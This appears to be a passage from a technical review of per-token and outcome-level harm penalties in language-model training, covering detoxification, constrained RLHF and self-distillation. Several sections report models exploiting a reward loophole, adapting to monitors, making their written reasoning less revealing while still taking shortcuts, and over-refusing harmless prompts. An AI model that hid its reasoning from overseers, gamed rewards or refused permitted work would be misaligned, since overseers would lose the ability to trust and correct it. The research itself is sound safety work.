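The incentive to reword grows with the length of the response when scores are summed, but not under the other two rules. Under the average rule, a systematic error of 0.02 stays at 0.02 however long the response is. The change rule has the same optimal policy as an outcome-level penalty with the same scorer, so it gives the same incentive to reword.

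### Harm that no single token carries

Some systematic errors come from how little text the scorer reads. Suppose a text is harmful only if it combines two pieces of information, and the scorer rates each piece separately. It should give each piece a score of 0, since each appears in many harmless texts. A text with both pieces then also scores 0. No set of separate scores can represent this kind of harm, however good the training data.

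A scorer that reads all the text so far doesn't have this problem. In the bath example, it can give "bleach" no penalty and penalize "ammonia" based on the words before it. The problem comes from the scorer's limited context, and a per-token penalty can use a scorer with more context.

Other harm has no clear position in the text, even with full context. An answer about a medicine may be dangerous because it leaves out a warning, even if every sentence in it is true. The warning could still appear until the response ends. A running estimate can penalize the omission at the end marker, but a scorer that only detects harmful words will miss it.

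Unfinished text can also mislead a scorer in the opposite direction. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) observed that 20 tokens can be too few to judge whether a text is toxic. Stopping mid-word could also leave a fragment that looked like a swearword and set off the classifier. The classifier tended to agree more with human raters on longer samples. Each of their samples had one cut-off point, whereas a per-token penalty needs a score after every token.

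### What early detoxification did to harmless text

The crudest harm scorer is a list of forbidden words. It misses any harmful text that is worded differently and penalizes harmless uses of the listed words. Welbl and colleagues point out that C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, had already been filtered with such a list, which also excluded some non-toxic text.

They then tested toxicity classifiers in place of a word list. Using a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they tried removing toxic documents from its training data, rejecting toxic outputs, and steering the model away from toxicity as it generated text. They filtered the training data and measured the results with Perspective, the classifier Wu and colleagues later used for their sentence-level reward, and used separate classifiers for the other two methods. Filtering both the training data and the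 outputs cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a non-toxic prompt would count as toxic from 44% to 1%.

Human raters also found less toxicity, so the detoxification methods did more than change the wording. But after strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective still rated as very likely toxic were false alarms. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations with a toxicity score above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

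Part of this is arithmetic, since false alarms make up a larger share of what a classifier flags once most of the truly toxic text is gone. But the models had also changed. The original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on text about women. The filtered models also lost more ability to predict text about marginalized ethnic groups and text in African-American English.

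*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traced such effects to classifiers' training labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. Also, many toxic comments target minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat any mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity.

One study tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2, an early language model, and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. When the study gradually increased the strength of another method, this ratio reached almost 400 at the strongest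 setting.

A rapid increase like this would follow from the formula for the optimal policy, because λ multiplies the scorer's error inside an exponential. However, neither group trained models with reinforcement learning, so their numbers can't be applied to a safety penalty. Both also studied harmless text that scorers rate too high, so their results provide little evidence about harmful text that scorers rate too low. Overrating harmless text still matters for a summed penalty, which would be largest for long answers in a dialect that the scorer rates too high.

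### Suppressing toxic tokens in the training data

Later work applied the penalty to individual tokens. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, estimated how much each token in a model's training data contributes to toxic output. They marked the worst tokens and changed the training loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small. If p_j is the probability that the model gives token j and M is the set of marked tokens, the loss is

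$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j\notin M}\log p_j+\lambda\sum_{j\in M}\log p_j$$

The first part of the loss is ordinary next-token prediction, and the second makes marked tokens less likely. The second part has no lower limit, because log p_j keeps falling as p_j approaches zero. Coalson and colleagues found that marking up to 2% of all tokens worked best.

This method penalizes harm per token, but it isn't reinforcement learning. The model trains on fixed text and doesn't write its own responses, so it can't find wordings that a scorer would rate lower. Context was still a problem, because toxicity often spans several words or sentences. In early tests, marking the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbors worked substantially better than marking the highest-scoring tokens alone.

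The method reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary training, and by up to a factor of three compared with alignment methods such as DPO. These results may somewhat overstate the reduction. The classifier that measured toxicity had also selected the toxic examples that guided the choice of tokens, so both steps could have missed toxicity that it doesn't recognize. The completions were also at most 20 tokens long, the length that Welbl and colleagues had criticized.

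### Penalty strength and adaptation

The most detailed experiment on training against an imperfect scorer concerns reward hacking rather than harmful text. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems. A loophole in the environment let the model get the reward without solving the problem. They added a monitor, either a probe or a judge model, and ran each setup with ten random seeds. Every penalty was a single number for the whole response.

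Without a monitor, all ten runs learned to use the loophole. With a simple penalty for flagged responses, most still did.

The researchers then varied how strongly the monitor affected training. They made the penalty proportional to the monitor's score, applied a fixed penalty when the score exceeded a threshold, or dropped flagged responses from training. They also changed the threshold and set the penalty's weight at half, one or two times the reward for a correct solution. To compare these versions, they divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 training steps, before hacking appeared.

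Stronger signals correlated with fewer failed runs (−0.65). A run failed if the model hacked or if it degenerated, meaning that it solved less than half as many problems as the original model without hacking. With probes, stronger signals also correlated with more adaptation to the monitor, but much more weakly (−0.24). The researchers measured adaptation by comparing the probe's scores on the internal activity of the trained and original models.

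The strongest version, proportional penalties at double weight, degenerated in 40% of runs. Nearly every response then received some penalty, including honest attempts, and a worthless answer that the monitor rated low could score better than a serious attempt that failed. False alarms could create the same problem for a summed per-token penalty. Degeneration was rare overall, occurring in 12 of the project's 670 runs.

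Dropping flagged responses avoided the measured adaptation to probes but didn't reliably stop the hacking. Even when the researchers used the true labels to drop every hack, four of ten runs still learned to hack. Dropping a response keeps the model from being rewarded for it but doesn't train the model to avoid the behavior.

### Random errors do less damage

To test how much a monitor's accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

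A short calculation shows why. Suppose a monitor is right with probability a, whatever the response looks like, and a flag costs λ. A hack then costs aλ on average and an honest response costs (1 − a)λ. Every response pays at least (1 − a)λ, which doesn't affect the optimal policy, so the effective penalty for hacking is the difference:

$$a\lambda-(1-a)\lambda=(2a-1)\lambda$$

Random errors by the monitor reduce the effective penalty to 80% of λ at 90% accuracy and 40% of λ at 70% accuracy. A developer can compensate by raising λ. This doesn't work for a real monitor that consistently misses one kind of hack, because responses that are never flagged receive no penalty, however large λ is.

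The researchers also calculated the average reward for hacking under the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. A correct solution earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag subtracted 3. Hacking therefore earned 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earned about 1.25, assuming the model solved roughly 35% of the problems, as it did when hacking usually began to increase rapidly. By the same arithmetic, hacking earns more than honest attempts if the monitor's accuracy is below about 83%. For a model that could solve every problem, honest attempts would earn more at any accuracy above 50%.

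The loophole can therefore be the better choice for a model that hasn't learned to solve the problems, even if the optimal policy would avoid it. If so, easier problems should reduce hacking. Without any monitor, the share of runs that hacked fell from 100% to 60% on the easiest set.

### Checking whether a monitor still works

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its usefulness during training. Four monitors scored about equally well on the same test beforehand, but the more capable ones remained more effective as training went on. Models trained against GLM 5.1 ended up solving 19.4% of the problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B.

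Testing with a different judge offers only partial protection. In three runs, the accuracy of the Qwen3 235B judge dropped by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in those runs, dropped by 30% to 34%. This weakens any safety result that relies on a second judge, including the Qwen Team's test of its guard-trained models. However, Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better.

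A probe can also get worse at detecting hacks during a run in which no hacking appears. In one such run, a very sensitive probe initially flagged about 60% of responses, all of them falsely, and training gradually brought this close to zero. When the researchers then tested the probe on known hacks, it caught 48% of them, down from 89%. Penalties for false alarms alone had been enough to cause this drop.

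This adaptation is not inevitable. In another task, the model wrote short biographies and could get a higher reward by inventing facts. A simple judge penalty had no effect on the invented facts, but a more capable judge with a lower threshold stopped them. The same approach with a probe had little effect.

Each response received one penalty, so these experiments show the effect of the penalty's strength but not of its position in the text. Wong and colleagues compared "dense" with "sparse" rewards and found no clear difference in hacking, but their dense reward gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. A per-token safety penalty would show more precisely which words the scorer penalizes. That could help a model avoid harm sooner or find wordings that the scorer misses.

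### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a penalty can change what the reasoning mentions without changing what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

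The 26% increase suggests that the silent share grew mainly because silent shortcuts became more common, not because the penalty removed openly discussed ones. In the table above, by contrast, the reworded share grew while total harm fell. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, silent ones roughly quadrupled and openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. The penalty may not have caused the overall increase, since the task reward may have favored shortcuts anyway. The decline in mentions is easier to attribute to the penalty, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view.

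Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *CoT Monitoring* that penalizing signs of reward hacking in a model's reasoning can make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the hacking.

A per-token harm penalty applies to the model's reasoning as well as its answer unless the developer excludes the reasoning. A model often has to name a danger in its reasoning to avoid it. For example, it might note that mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gas and then warn the user. A token scorer could penalize that note even though the answer is safe. The optimal policy would then favor responses that give the same answer but discuss the risk less in the reasoning.

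Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A developer using a per-token penalty can also leave the reasoning unpenalized by setting the score of every reasoning token to zero. This may not remove the pressure entirely. Wong and colleagues cite later work suggesting that a monitor that reads only the final output can also make the reasoning less open.

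## How does a limit on accumulated harm differ from a fixed penalty?

A fixed penalty subtracts a set amount of reward per unit of harm, and that amount determines how much harm the optimal policy causes. With a harm limit, the developer instead chooses the maximum level of harm, and the optimal policy is the one that gets the most reward while staying within it. A fixed penalty of the right size has the same optimal policy as a limit on average harm, but usually no fixed penalty has the same optimal policy as a limit that applies to every response.

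### A limit on average harm

The usual framework for limiting accumulated harm is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds costs and budgets to the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes the version for text. Each token can incur several kinds of cost, and the goal is to maximize reward while keeping the expected total of each cost within its budget.

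With one kind of harm and a KL penalty, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[D(y)]\le d$$

Here D(y) is the sum of a response's token scores, d is the limit, and the averages cover all prompts and responses. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the limit to the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0, which gives the Lagrangian:

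$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[D(y)]-d\big)$$

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy. The policy that maximizes L is therefore π_λ, the optimal policy under a fixed penalty of λ per unit of harm. Suppose its expected harm is exactly d. Then for any policy π that respects the limit,

$$J(\pi)\ \le\ L(\pi,\lambda)\ \le\ L(\pi_\lambda,\lambda)\ =\ J(\pi_\lambda)$$

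The left inequality holds because π's expected harm is at most d, which makes the added term nonnegative. No policy within the limit does better than π_λ, so training with the fixed penalty already solves the constrained problem.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give conditions under which a suitable λ exists. Rewards and harm scores must be bounded, and some policy must have expected harm strictly below d (Slater's condition). They also show how expected harm responds to the weight:

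$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[D]=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(D)\big]\le 0$$

Expected harm never rises as λ rises, so a developer can find the right λ by binary search. In the earlier example of the stained bath, a safe answer and a dangerous one each have a task reward of 1, a refusal has 0, and β is 0.5. If only the dangerous answer counts as harm, with a score of 1, the limits and weights match up as follows:

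| Limit on average harm | Matching λ | Safe answer | Refusal | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 46.8% | 6.3% | 46.8% |
| 0.107 | 1 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 0.01 | 2.23 | 87.2% | 11.8% | 1% |
| 0 | none | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0% |

A limit of 0.5 has no effect, because the policy meets it without any penalty. A limit of 0 violates Slater's condition, because no policy can have less than zero harm. With any finite λ, the policy still gives the dangerous answer with nonzero probability.

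A fixed penalty and a limit on accumulated harm have different effects when the mix of prompts changes. If half of the prompts gave no opportunity for harm, a λ of 1.88 would be enough to keep average harm at 0.01. If users then asked only about stained baths, average harm would double with λ fixed at 1.88, and meeting the limit would require raising λ to 2.23.

Under a limit, a developer can also rescale the harm scores without changing the optimal policy, as long as the limit d is rescaled too. Multiplying both by five reduces the matching penalty weight λ to a fifth. But adding a constant to every response's total harm can change the optimal policy under a limit, though not under a fixed penalty. Adding 3, for example, uses up 3 units of the limit.

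Harm enters the constrained problem only through D, so the timing of the token scores matters no more than it does under a fixed penalty, but the rule for combining them still matters. In the earlier example with four responses, the harmless 100-token answer had a summed score of 2.0 from false alarms, and the refusal had 0.1. A limit of 1 on the average sum requires a λ of about 1.92, which gives the refusal a probability of 57% and the harmless answer only 30%.

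### Safe RLHF and its adaptive weight

Developers rarely know the right λ before training, but they can adjust it during training. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this approach to language models in *Safe RLHF*. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled each one as safe or unsafe. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm, which gives unsafe responses a positive score and safe ones a negative score.

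The safety labels are necessary because a limit depends on where zero is, which rankings alone can't show.

During training, the researchers tracked a recent average of the cost, C̄, and updated the weight with a step size α:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C-d)$$

The weight on the cost rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. After three rounds, human annotators rated 2.45% of responses to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B. Each round also used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the previous model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the adaptive weight alone.

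Dai and colleagues also compared the adaptive weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, improved performance on one goal but worsened it on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved performance on both, but less than the adaptive weight did. This seems to contradict the Lagrangian argument, which implies that some fixed weight should do equally well.

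One possible explanation is that the right weight lay between the values tested. Another is that training never reached the optimum, in which case the path of λ matters as well as its final value. A third comes from the KL penalty. Dai and colleagues placed both the reward and the harm cost on the last token and spread only the KL penalty over all tokens. They subtracted the KL penalty from the reward and also added it to the cost, then divided the combined objective by 1 + λ. For a response y, this adds up to

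$$\frac{R-\lambda C}{1+\lambda}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

With λ held fixed, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp((R − λC)/((1 + λ)β)). As λ grows, the exponent approaches −C/β instead of falling without limit, so even a huge λ leaves some harm. A fixed-weight run with an ordinary KL penalty would divide R − λC only by β, so at λ = 1 its exponent would be twice as large. The comparison between fixed and adaptive weights may therefore also reflect different KL strengths.

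*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, uses the same update for λ and likewise includes the KL term in both reward and cost. Although the formalism is token-by-token, experiments like that of Dai and colleagues score harm once per response and apply only the KL penalty at each token, so they provide no evidence about per-token harm penalties.

An adaptive weight also doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the model is to meet it.

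### A limit on every response

Dai and colleagues first set a limit on every response, then relaxed it to a limit on the average because the stricter version is hard to achieve with reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) makes the same change because the stricter version requires every possible response to comply.

The optimal policy under the strict version is nevertheless easy to write down. It removes all responses above the limit and treats the rest as if there were no safety penalty:

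$$\pi^*(y|x)\ \propto\ \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(R(x,y)/\beta) & \text{if } D(y)\le d\\ 0 & \text{if } D(y)>d\end{cases}$$

This requires every prompt to have at least one possible response within the limit. An ordinary language model can only approach this ideal, because it gives every token a nonzero probability.

Suppose a prompt has three responses with the same task reward and the same probability under the reference policy. Their harm scores are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and β is 1:

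| Rule | Harm 0 | Harm 0.4 | Harm 0.6 | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.5 on every response | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 5 | 84% | 11% | 4% | 0.07 |

The limit removes the worst response but does not favor a harmless response over one just inside the limit. The fixed penalty discourages both harmful responses and leaves much less harm on average, though it still sometimes allows the worst one. A limit on every response therefore suits harm that becomes serious only above some threshold. If small harms add up across many users, a fixed penalty on each unit of harm is more suitable.

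### Safety compensation

A policy can meet a limit on average harm while being too cautious on some prompts and harmful on others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's response to one prompt has a harm score of −10 and its response to another has a score of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe.

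Adding task rewards shows why training might lead to such a policy. Suppose that the two prompts are equally common, there is no KL penalty, and each prompt has two possible responses:

| Prompt | Response | Task reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain safe answer | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | Overcautious answer | 2 | −10 |
| 2 | Harmful answer | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Safe alternative | 2 | −1 |

The sensible policy gives the plain safe answer to prompt 1 and the safe alternative to prompt 2, for a total reward of 5. A policy that gives the overcautious answer to prompt 1 and the harmful answer to prompt 2 also meets the limit, and it has a total reward of 7. The best policy under the limit always gives the harmful answer to prompt 2 and gives the overcautious answer to prompt 1 37.5% of the time. Its average cost is exactly 0 and its total reward is 7.625.

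A fixed penalty has the same problem. The overcautious answer scores higher than the plain one once λ exceeds 1/8, because it incurs a smaller penalty, but the safe alternative scores higher than the harmful answer only once λ exceeds 1/2. As λ rises, the policy therefore becomes overcautious on prompt 1 well before it stops causing harm on prompt 2.

Peng and colleagues solve this by replacing the cost C with max(C, 0), so a response no longer gets extra reward for being safer than the limit requires. In the example, any λ above 0.6 then makes the sensible policy optimal. The average of max(C, 0) is zero only if no response exceeds the limit, so a limit on every response can be written as a penalty on an average.

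Peng and colleagues' algorithm takes every response's helpfulness into account but penalizes its cost, C, only when the response exceeds the limit. After each batch, the penalty weight λ rises in proportion to the average of max(C, 0), up to a fixed cap, and never falls. Peng and colleagues don't treat λ as an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, because a limit on every response may violate Slater's condition. Because λ is capped, the final policy can still assign some probability to unsafe responses.

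They tested the method on Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released:

| Model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Within limit, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
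| Llama3.2-3B | Fine-tuning only | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Rectified | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, low-cost responses compensated for high-cost ones. The average cost was well below 0, yet 23% of responses were above the limit. In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model that already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average limit didn't make it safer, while training with the rectified version reduced the number of unsafe responses.

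The cost model in the fifth column also supplied the training signal, so the GPT-4 ratings are more independent evidence. Those ratings are much lower for every model, partly because GPT-4 judged different prompts, but the rectified method still ranks first in both cases. Training again applied a single cost to the last token, so these results concern how the objective treats safe responses, not how densely the penalty is applied.

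### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a penalty that applies only above the limit, but they apply it to average harm and keep its weight fixed. Leaving aside the KL penalty, their objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-d,\,0\big)$$

This is a hinge penalty, which is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Peng and colleagues remove negative costs from each response before averaging, whereas Pandit and colleagues average first, which still allows safety compensation. With costs between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.5, a response with a cost of 0.1 can make up for one with a cost of 0.9. Pandit and colleagues deliberately limit the average, arguing that a limit on every response would make optimization brittle.

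A hinge penalty needs less tuning than an ordinary fixed penalty. Let λ* be the weight at which an ordinary penalty just meets the limit. With any hinge weight above λ*, the penalty applies only to harm beyond the limit and outweighs any reward that harm can add, so the optimal policy is the same as under the average limit. In the bath example with a limit of 0.01, every hinge weight above 2.23 gives the dangerous answer a probability of 1%. An ordinary penalty with λ = 10 would reduce that probability to about two in a billion, which is far stricter than the limit, though it may be what the developer wants.

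Pandit and colleagues prove a different guarantee that doesn't require knowing λ*. If rewards are at most R_max, a weight of at least R_max/ε keeps average harm below d + ε. If average harm were higher, the penalty would be larger than any possible reward, and a policy within the limit would score better. Their proof assumes that the policy within the limit earns a reward of at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the same argument needs twice the weight.

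The guarantee can also be weak in practice. One of the paper's tests fixes the weight at 30. If rewards can reach 10, the guarantee then allows average harm to exceed the limit by up to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Human reviewers compared responses from the new method and Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They rated the new method's response less harmful in 677 cases and the Safe RLHF response less harmful in 455. They rated the new method's response more helpful in 602 cases and the Safe RLHF response more helpful in 503. On 120 prompts designed to bypass safety training, the study's own cost model classified 106 of the new method's responses as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF.

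It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the hinge penalty, because Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model at the same time. They had found that the old model reacted to alarming words. For example, it rated a response that said to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because the response mentioned lock picking. They also showed that when the training data has many rankings and few safety labels, training can push the cost of a safe response above zero. This error is especially damaging for a limit, which depends on a correct zero point.

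One test varied only the weight. When the weight changed between 3 and 10, many responses to the adversarial prompts remained unsafe, while a fixed weight of 30 brought all responses within the limit. Since 30 is at least three times the changing weight, this may show only that a stronger penalty prevents more harm.

### Tracking the remaining harm budget

A limit on accumulated harm can also guide a model while it writes. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, do this without changing the model's weights. Their system, InferenceGuard, starts each response with a harm budget and subtracts the cost of each token. Without discounting, the budget that remains after t tokens is

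$$B_t=B_{t-1}-h_t,\qquad B_0=d$$

Ji and colleagues add the remaining budget, B_t, to the state and impose an infinite penalty when it runs out. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, with no penalty weight λ to tune. In practice they use a large finite penalty. Their method, InferenceGuard, repeatedly samples short blocks of tokens from the unchanged model and keeps the most promising. A small network, the critic, predicts whether the budget will last to the end and how good the finished response will be.

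In many environments, the extra variable is essential because you can't tell from the state alone how much of the budget is left. In text, the state is the whole prefix. If the scorer always gives the same text the same score, the prefix and d determine B_t, so a policy that reads the prefix can in principle do everything that a policy with the extra variable can.

The budget variable is still useful in practice, because the critic doesn't have to infer past harm from the text and one critic can handle different budgets. The variable would also provide new information if the scores were random. But the infinite penalty is what changes the optimal policy, by imposing a limit on every response, and the budget variable only makes that limit easier to enforce.

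If no token can have a negative harm score, per-token scores let the system discard a response as soon as it exceeds the limit. The total can never fall back below the limit, so discarding the response early doesn't change which finished responses are allowed. Early discarding doesn't work under the change rule, because a system that stopped at "Mix bleach and ammonia" would never reach a correction that cancels the harm.

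"Almost surely" in the paper's title means with a probability of one. The argument is short: if a policy had any chance of exhausting the budget, the infinite penalty would make its expected cost infinite, so a policy with a finite expected cost must always stay within the budget. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Token costs are never negative. Dai and colleagues' cost model, which Ji and colleagues used to measure harm, gives safe text negative scores, so it meets this assumption only if something removes them.
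- Some policy can always stay within the budget.
- The system finds the optimal policy. With a finite penalty n, even an optimal policy may exceed the budget occasionally. If the other costs of a response lie between 0 and M and n applies once at the end, the probability of this is at most M/n.
- The critic's internal representation of the text preserves all relevant costs and transitions.

Even if all of these hold, the guarantee covers only harm that the scorer detects.

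With a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's responses within the limit, and 100% of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which Safe RLHF had already made safer. The other 9% of Alpaca responses exceeded the budget, which shows the gap between the theorem's optimal policy and a search with a limited number of samples.

Ji and colleagues also tried the budget variable with two methods that choose one token at a time, but it didn't help. The variable had no effect until the budget ran out, and by then these methods could no longer recover. A hard limit therefore needs some form of lookahead to be useful while the model generates text.

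One of these methods, ARGS, was also tested with an ordinary weighted harm penalty at every token. Its answers were safe but scored poorly for helpfulness, because most of them were very short. Ji and colleagues attribute the short answers to the model avoiding a breach of the limit. The stopping condition predicts the same effect for summed penalties. This experiment tests that directly with harm scores, although the penalty was used to choose tokens and not to train the model.

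## What if the per-token signal comes from a safety-instructed copy of the model?

A developer can replace the harm scorer with a copy of the model that has been given safety instructions, and penalize the model at each token for differing from the copy. These penalties add up to a measure of how far the model is from the copy, so the optimal policy is to behave exactly like the copy, whether or not the copy is safe or useful.

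Researchers call this on-policy self-distillation. Distillation means training one model to imitate another. Here both start out as the same model, and the one in training learns from text it writes itself. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) compares the method to context distillation, an earlier way to make a model behave as if it still had instructions that it no longer sees. Training repeats three steps:

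1. The model answers a prompt without safety instructions.
2. A frozen copy reads the instructions, the prompt and the answer so far, and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

### What the penalties add up to

Write π_c for the policy of the instructed copy. The simplest version is the ordinary KL penalty with the instructed copy as the reference policy and no task reward. By the chain rule, its per-token terms again add up to a log-ratio for the whole response:

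$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_c(y_t|x,y_{<t})}=\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_c(y|x)}$$

The average of this total over the model's own responses is KL(π‖π_c), so only the copy's policy minimizes it. Stopping early doesn't avoid the penalty, because the end marker is also a token and incurs a penalty where the copy would have continued.

Some methods instead use the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π_c‖π), at each point in the model's text. These terms don't sum to a single divergence over whole responses, but they are all zero when the two models agree, so the minimum is the same.

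To see what this objective rewards, compare the copy with the original model, π_0. Training towards the copy has the same optimum as ordinary training with π_0 as the reference policy and a total reward of

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_c(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

This reward measures how much the instructions change the probability of a response, and real harm appears nowhere in it. Suppose the instructions make the copy refuse most questions about stained baths. With β = 1, the implied rewards are:

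| Response | Original model | Instructed copy | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 47% | 9% | −1.7 |
| Refusal | 6% | 90% | +2.7 |
| Dangerous answer | 47% | 1% | −3.9 |

Compared with a refusal, the safe answer loses 4.4 points and the dangerous answer loses 6.6, so the safe answer receives two-thirds of the dangerous answer's penalty. An accurate outcome-level penalty would leave the odds of the safe answer against the refusal at about 8 to 1, but the per-token penalty lowers them to 1 to 10.

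### Copying a model that may only refuse

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a version called OPSA in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They instructed the copy to give only a brief refusal to harmful prompts, without offering safer alternatives or educational versions, and to answer harmless prompts directly, without refusing or adding disclaimers. The developer therefore has to label every training prompt as harmful or harmless.

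The researchers trained five reasoning models and compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes a model on a fixed set of its own responses, including refusals that it wrote under instructions to refuse. Both methods used the same source of prompts. The table shows average rates of harmful responses on three tests and of refusals on two sets of harmless prompts:

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, ThinkSafe | Harmful, OPSA | Over-refusal, ThinkSafe | Over-refusal, OPSA |
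|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 19.0% | 15.4% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 13.9% | 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 4.1% |

Before training, the models refused fewer than 2% of the harmless prompts on average. OPSA made all five much less harmful but more likely to refuse harmless prompts. It did better than ThinkSafe on each measure in four of the five models. Part of its advantage on over-refusal may come from the instructions to be helpful, because ThinkSafe's answers to harmless prompts came from the model without them. ThinkSafe also trains on every token, so the comparison doesn't test per-token penalties against outcome-level ones.

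Measured over-refusal also depends heavily on the test prompts. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, used a different set of 2,885 harmless prompts and found that ThinkSafe raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 6.0% to 44.6%. OPSA might also show more over-refusal on those prompts.

Stronger instructions made OPSA's models safer but more likely to over-refuse. Fu and colleagues tried three instructions on Qwen3-1.7B, which turned 19%, 58% and 66% of the copy's responses to harmful prompts from unsafe to safe. After training, the rate of harmful responses on one test was 42%, 16% and 9%. On one set of harmless prompts, their average over-refusal rate rose from 0% to 9% and 19%, with wide variation between runs, although the researchers report no corresponding increase. The copy had instructions to help with harmless prompts, so these refusals probably spread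 from the training on harmful prompts and weren't part of the optimal policy.

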